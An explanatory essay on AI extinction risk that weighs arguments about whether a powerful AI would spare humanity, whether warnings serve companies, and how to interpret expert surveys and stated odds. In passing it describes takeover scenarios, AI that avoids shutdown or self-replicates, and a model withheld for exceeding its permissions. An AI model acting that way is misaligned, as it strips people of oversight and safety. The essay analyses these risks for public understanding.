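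An AI with ambitions in space would give up very little by sparing people. The Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, and the AI could capture all the rest. On this view, people survive if the AI cares about them even very slightly.

Yudkowsky has replied that even if sparing us took only a tiny fraction of an AI's resources, the AI would still have to want to do it. A man with $170 billion could give a stranger $77, which is about the same fraction of his wealth, and he almost never does. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks an AI would spare us just because it would give up so little. It is less convincing if training leaves an AI with some faint concern for people, which it might, since the AI will have learned from a huge amount of text by people who mostly think human lives matter. Gowers notes that the nicer we are to animals, the easier it is to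 hope, perhaps unrealistically, that a superhuman AI would be nice to us.

People mostly want tigers to survive and spend small sums on saving them, but have still destroyed most of the tigers' habitat. An AI that cared about humanity to the same degree might keep a few thousand people in a reserve. Nearly everyone else would die and humanity would be permanently disempowered, but it wouldn't be extinct.

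The commenter's argument implies that an AI has the strongest reason to kill people while it is weak, because that is when it has the most to fear from them. RAND's work suggests that a weak AI would struggle to reach everyone, and by the time an AI could, it would have little to fear. Extinction therefore seems most likely as a side effect, if a powerful AI that doesn't care about people makes the planet uninhabitable. Even a reader who is convinced that AI will take over should give extinction a lower probability than takeover, and how much lower depends almost entirely on whether she expects the AI to care about people at all.

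### Do the warnings serve the companies?

Some critics don't address these arguments, because they doubt the people who make them. Axios reports that many people took Hubinger's post for a communications blunder or "fear marketing". Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public weeks later, at a valuation of perhaps $2 trillion. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, says in The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) that for some people the warnings might be partly a marketing strategy. Ball thinks the industry cultivates a myth of men so brilliant that their creations are dangerous.

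The charge that a company gains by telling customers its product may kill them makes some sense, though the gain isn't obvious. A dangerous technology sounds like a powerful one, which may attract investors. Executives who warn of distant dangers also get a say in writing the rules, and may draw attention away from harm their products do now.

*Examining Popular Arguments* finds no evidence of the first effect. Investment in generative AI nearly octupled in a year, to $25.2 billion, while talk of extinction was growing, but the simpler explanation is that ChatGPT made people excited about AI, which led to both the investment and the fear.

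There is better evidence that many of the people giving warnings mean what they say. Bostrom published his book eight years before ChatGPT came out. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, and Coxon gave up his equity. Antena 3's *Un geniu al fizicii lucrează la formula care ar putea opri apocalipsa*, relaying a report in the New York Times, describes people in the AI safety movement who have put off having children or stopped saving for retirement. It also mentions critics who see the movement in Berkeley as an echo chamber because its members share houses, an office building and the same grim predictions. This evidence counts against the charge that they are lying, but they could still be wrong, since sincere people can mislead one another.

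Most of the people who signed the Royal Society letter have no commercial interest in AI. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, addresses the question of hype and says mathematicians can see for themselves how fast AI is developing. Terence Tao, who published the post on his blog, supports the letter but was not eligible to sign because he has worked with AI companies.

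Sceptics have interests too. LeCun has founded a company to develop an alternative to language models, so he gains if investors lose confidence in them. The writer Mark O'Connell, who has never believed the argument for extinction, mentions in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us* (2026) that Anthropic owes him several thousand dollars for using his books. Gowers admits that he avoided thinking about extinction because he was afraid of having to do something about it.

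It is fairer to criticize Yudkowsky's record than his motives. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, points out that Yudkowsky once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010, but adds that someone can be overconfident, inconsistent and a serial doom-monger "and still be right". The failed prediction is a good reason to discount Yudkowsky's confidence, but not to reject an argument that readers can check for themselves, such as the one about instrumental goals.

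If an executive would warn about extinction whether or not the danger was real, because the warning helps his company, it is no better as evidence than a *Terminator* film. A reader should return to the probability she gave extinction before he spoke, but she has no reason to go lower. To argue that the danger is smaller than she thought, a critic needs evidence about AI, such as signs that the feedback loop is stalling or that training reliably produces systems that accept correction.

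Actions that hurt the people or companies taking them are harder to explain away than warnings. Someone who posts a warning on X gives up nothing and may gain publicity. When OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, it gave up revenue and told its customers that it couldn't control its best model. That is fairly good evidence that OpenAI had a real problem, but the problem was a model that exceeded its permissions, which is still a long way from one that could kill everyone.

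## How to read surveys and stated odds

In September 2026, BBC Newsnight asked Geoffrey Hinton how likely AI is to wipe out humanity in the next ten years, and he replied that 10% was not unreasonable. He also said "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Hubinger's similar figure was already in the news, so Hinton may have been judging a number he had heard rather than making his own estimate.

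Some researchers give much higher numbers. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the risk of extinction at about 50%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports both figures and says that Irving gave no date.

Surveys at least put the same question to many people. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times. The third survey, in autumn 2023, collected answers from 2,778 people who had recently published in leading AI venues (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). AI Impacts ran the fourth in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026, when the answers were more than 18 months old (Portfolio, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, 2026).

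The Forecasting Research Institute also collects estimates from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting political and economic events. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes the institute's 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. The institute now surveys a standing panel, most recently for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

| Who | When | Outcome | Time limit | Result |
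|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | AI causes extinction | 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| AI specialists in the tournament | 2022 | AI causes extinction | 2100 | Median 3% |
| AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
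| Expert panel, if AI progress is slow | May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe in which over 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | Median 2% |
| Expert panel, if AI progress is rapid | May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe in which over 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | Median 10% |
| Users of the forecasting site Metaculus | July 2026 | Arrival of the "first general AI system" | None | October 2032 |
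| Hinton | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | 10% |

The figure of 10% appears three times in the table, with a different meaning each time. Hinton's is the most alarming, because a 10% risk in every decade until 2100 would add up to more than 50%. The panel's 10% covers the whole period to 2100, applies only if AI progress is rapid, and includes disasters that more than seven billion people would survive. The Metaculus figure is about when a technology will arrive, not the probability of a catastrophe.

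### One question in several wordings

Grace and colleagues asked each researcher for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", using one of three versions of the question chosen at random.

| Cause and time limit in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
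| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The second version describes a narrower event than the first, because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction. Respondents still gave it a higher probability on average. A gap that large between the two means would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred, and the 2022 survey showed the same pattern. The forecasters in Istanbul made the same error about Poland. Both groups may have the same excuse, that the longer wording reminded them of a route they hadn't considered.

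The 100-year limit made little difference. Either the researchers think nearly all the risk falls within a century, or they paid little attention to the limit.

The survey also asked almost all respondents to assume that AI will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and then to divide 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. On average they gave 9% to "extremely bad", with human extinction listed as an example. That is a little over half the mean for the first version above. If anything, the assumption should have raised the answer, since AI that never becomes so capable is presumably less dangerous. One explanation, from support theory, is that a list that includes good outcomes reminds people of reasons to expect them.

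AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the survey on the grounds that several versions of the question got similar answers. The medians were similar, all 5% or 10%, but none of the versions tested the change of wording that seems to matter most, which is giving example odds for other rare events first. Grace and colleagues cite a study by Karger and others in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI in two formats. When people saw such examples first, their estimates were lower by a factor of nearly a million. Grace and colleagues think AI researchers may be less susceptible to this effect because they are used to numbers, but they haven't tested it.

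Medians can also exaggerate a change. Between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, the median for the first version doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People like round numbers, so few answer 7% or 8%. If 51 out of 100 people answer 5% or less, and two of them switch to 10%, the median jumps from 5% to 10%. The spread of answers is more informative. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers in the 2024 survey gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more. He writes that a non-expert can usually trust an expert consensus, but that there isn't one here.

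Polls that use words instead of numbers are even harder to interpret. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% of the 1,770 American adults YouGov surveyed in October 2025 thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. But members of the public on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave only a 35% probability that AI would cause an event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The samples and deadlines differ, but it is hard to believe that the public thinks human extinction is more likely than an AI disaster that kills 50 people. Perhaps many people say "somewhat likely" when they mean only that something could happen.

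In October 2026, Cybernews asked 103 researchers how plausible it was that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. About 30% called it very plausible and another 33% somewhat plausible, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Someone can call a risk very plausible and still give it a probability of 2%, so this result doesn't mean that 64% of researchers expect a catastrophe.

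### Who answers

In 2024, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, of which it could use 1,580. When it pooled the three versions of the extinction question, 51% of those who answered gave at least a 10% chance. The share among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 5%, if nobody who ignored the invitation would have given such a high answer, to about 95%, if all of them would have. Neither extreme is believable, but the range shows how much the result depends on people who didn't reply.

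There are reasons to think respondents were not very different from non-respondents. *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* explains that AI Impacts usually offered to pay people for completing its 2022 survey and didn't mention AI risk in the invitation. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal version of the 2023 study, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found that most groups they compared had responded at similar rates. But researchers can only compare groups by what they know about non-respondents, such as where those people work, and they don't know how much non-respondents worry about extinction.

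Who ends up answering a survey could bias its results in either direction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the complaint that the survey's questions promote the idea of an existential threat. Sceptics annoyed by the questions may not answer them. But people who choose a career in AI may be unusually hopeful about it, a bias that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) mentions in its review of such surveys.

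Other samples are much more selective. Before any talks at the Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Kestin and Soares asked the audience a question adapted from the 2023 survey. The mean answer was 50.5%, three times that of the AI researchers. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, has published interviews with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies, including Irving and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Nanda gives odds of at least 10%, which he calls absurdly high. Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and admits that people on safety teams are overrepresented, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

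Employees of these companies may also know something that other researchers don't. Portfolio reports that the 2024 survey probably includes too few of them because their employers now publish less. In November 2026, METR concluded that AI development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. An outsider therefore can't easily tell whether insiders are more worried because of what they have seen or because of whom they work with. Grace and colleagues' finding that researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates is similarly hard to interpret, since thinking about the risk may have made them worry, or they may have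 thought about it because they were already worried.

Language models' answers to these surveys should carry almost no weight. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models the 2023 question. Language models learn from text that people have written, including articles about these surveys, so their answers are not independent of the surveys or of one another.

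### Why discussion didn't bring agreement

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and specialists could read one another's arguments for months and won money for persuading people. Their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction still ended far apart, at 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for specialists. This may have been because busy participants hadn't engaged properly with the other side's arguments.

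Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this explanation in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). They recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters, and had them discuss it for eight weeks. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. By the end each group could describe the other's arguments fairly well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of their disagreement.

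The researchers then looked for events before 2030 that would bring the groups closer together. The best candidate was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would, on average, close only about a twentieth of the gap. The groups mostly agreed about the next few years, and both thought that AI would probably surpass humans by 2100, but they disagreed about what would follow. The sceptics expected slower change and many chances for people to respond, and thought killing everyone would be very hard. They also wanted strong evidence before departing from the base rate for extinction. The worried group thought the arrival of something more intelligent than humans was already a strong reason to abandon that base rate.

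Over a thousand years, the difference was much smaller. The sceptics gave about a 30% chance of some extremely bad outcome from AI, and the worried group gave about 40%. Some of those outcomes are milder than extinction, so the figures don't show agreement about extinction. But they suggest that the sceptics' figure for 2100 is tiny partly because they expect things to take longer.

Superforecasters take some dangers from AI seriously. On the 2026 panel, they gave a median probability of 70% to an AI event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, compared with the experts' 62%.

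### Good forecasts of AI and good forecasts of extinction

Forecasters have mostly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave on average a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with 18 months of progress and finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

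The errors continued in 2026. A survey for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. Experts said 3.4 hours and superforecasters said 3.5, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April. By May 8, before the survey closed, METR had published a result for Claude Mythos close to those year-end forecasts.

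When the Institute later checked the tournament's short-term questions, the people who had done best on them had given neither higher nor lower estimates of extinction than everyone else. So this embarrassing record doesn't show that the specialists' 3% is better than the superforecasters' 0.38%. As with *AI 2027*, success at extending trends is weak evidence of skill at predicting the later steps, and nobody has scored forecasts of those.

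A forecaster who has underestimated AI should still revise her estimate of extinction, because some of the steps leading to it depend on how fast AI progresses. The panel's answers suggest by how much. Its median expert put the chance that AI kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If those are the only two possibilities and a forecaster gives rapid progress a 25% chance, her overall estimate is 4%. If recent results raise her probability of rapid progress to 75%, her estimate should double to 8%, which is still far below Irving's 50%.

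### The missing odds of dictatorship

Surveys of AI researchers mostly measure concern about authoritarian uses of AI. In 2023, 73% said that rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, and 86% said the same about misinformation. In 2024, about 70% felt this way about authoritarian control and 46% about a powerful AI with badly set goals. As Grace and colleagues acknowledge, people may call something concerning because it is likely, because it would be terrible, or both, so these figures don't show that researchers think dictatorship is more likely than a takeover by AI.

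Of the world's ten largest economies, the Economist Intelligence Unit classifies only China and Russia as authoritarian. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave about a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight will join them by 2040 if AI progress is rapid, and a 5% chance that at least three will. When the panel's forecasters weren't told to assume rapid progress, they expected little change overall. These are striking numbers for a group that includes the United States, Germany and Japan, but a country can become authoritarian without AI running its army, and it can later return to democracy.

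*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed experts about the centralisation of power. They put the chance that this would have catastrophic results between 2025 and 2030 at over 10%, even if governments and companies took practical precautions. But a financial loss of $100 billion, less than the cost of Hurricane Katrina, was enough to count as catastrophic.

None of these surveys included a question about the probability of a permanent dictatorship. The AI Impacts question may cover it unintentionally. A researcher who expects one man to rule everyone permanently could reasonably count that as "disempowerment of the human species", or could exclude it because a human would still be in charge. Nobody knows how many respondents counted it. Caplan's 5% is one of the few published estimates of the probability of lasting totalitarian rule.

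### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

Some critics think better surveys wouldn't help. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) objects that Hubinger's 10% sounds scientific although no data support it. She also mistakenly moves his deadline forward to 2030, as the Los Angeles Times did in its summary.

Narayanan and Kapoor made the most careful version of the argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They consider three ways to estimate a probability. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do with car crashes, but nothing like extinction by AI has ever happened, so there are no comparable cases to count. The second is to use an accepted model. Astronomers can estimate the risk from an asteroid, even a kind that has never hit a city, because they have an accepted model of how asteroids move, but nobody has one for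 how AI develops and affects society.

The remaining basis is personal judgement, which people can reasonably trust from a weather forecaster because she has a record. When she gives rain a 30% chance, it rains about 30% of the time. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no forecaster can build up such a record for rare and unprecedented disasters. Simple arithmetic supports their claim. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance and another gives each 0.1%. If none happens, the second forecaster looks better, but there was a 37% chance of that outcome even if the first was right. So even 100 disasters can't reliably separate two estimates that differ by a factor of ten, and human extinction can happen only once.

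They also argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes those people reasons they can examine, and that one expert's intuition isn't such a reason, even if he expresses it as a percentage.

These probabilities are unreliable, because estimates that differ a thousandfold among thoughtful people can't all be accurate. Carlsmith's premises are more useful than a single number because a critic can dispute them one by one, but each premise still rests on his judgement.

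### The optimiser's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes a further error that comes from choosing among unreliable estimates. If someone estimates many options and picks the one with the highest estimate, that estimate will usually be too high, even if her methods are unbiased.

Suppose ten dangers each have a true probability of 2%, and an analyst's estimates are typically wrong by one percentage point in either direction. The highest of her ten estimates will average about 3.5%. If she then advises a government to concentrate on that danger, she will have chosen it only because she overestimated it the most. Newspapers do something similar when they choose to quote the most alarming researcher. Nobody chooses a survey's median for being high, so this kind of selection doesn't inflate it.

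The standard correction is to move an estimate towards the average for comparable cases, and further if the estimate is less reliable. If true risks typically differ from 2% by one point, but estimates are wrong by two, the analyst should keep only a fifth of the difference:

2% + (1² / (1² + 2²)) × (10% − 2%) = 3.6%

Here 10% is her original estimate for AI. A sceptic would welcome this very large reduction, but it is justified only if AI belongs with the other nine dangers. If AI is a different kind of threat, as the worried group in the disagreement study believed, then 2% is the wrong figure to move towards. The correction therefore doesn't settle the argument about base rates, but it gives people a reason to trust the highest estimates least.

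### Acting on a doubtful number

Some people decline to give a number and describe the risk in words. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Christiano has written of a "meaningful risk" of losing control "in the very near term". He later saw a "reasonable chance" that, within six months, a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. A reader can't tell from these phrases whether he means 3% or 30%. Mother Jones calls the idea of a coup that soon an outlier even among people who worry about AI.

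In 1951, American intelligence analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked his colleagues what odds they had had in mind. He recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, even though they had all agreed to the same sentence. Numerical estimates, even bad ones, at least let people see that they disagree.

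A government that ignores p(doom) still has to decide whether to pay for precautions, and if it refuses, it is acting as if the risk were too small to justify the cost. It can work out how high the risk must be for a precaution to be worthwhile. Suppose compulsory audits of AI companies would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth, and a government would accept their cost to avoid a 0.1% chance of extinction. The audits are worthwhile if the risk is above 1%. The government only has to judge whether the risk is above or below 1%, which is much easier than choosing between 2% and 17%.

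A reader commenting on Hanania's article argues that 2% and 17% justify very similar policies, since either is far too high. That is true of the audits but not of every measure. Suppose a permanent worldwide ban would remove the risk completely, but people would accept its drawbacks only to avoid at least a 5% chance of extinction. The ban would then be worthwhile at 17% but not at 2%. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, even the audits would not be worthwhile. The disagreement between experts therefore matters for policy, though less than the range of their numbers suggests.

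Narayanan and Kapoor would object that this kind of calculation can justify almost anything, because extinction is so bad that action seems necessary even at a made-up probability of one in a million. They prefer policies that make sense whatever the probability is, such as protecting computer systems and preparing for pandemics. These are good policies, and a government should probably adopt them first. But someone still has to judge how likely disaster is before the government can decide what to do about a company that wants to train a system it can't control.

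Another comment on the same article raises a problem with using low forecasts to argue against regulation. Some forecasters may be optimistic because they expect governments to act. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance that governments will pass strict laws, and puts the risk at 1% if they do and 20% if they don't. Her overall estimate is 2.9%. A minister who reads only that figure might decide that strict laws are unnecessary, even though her estimate is low because she expects them to pass.
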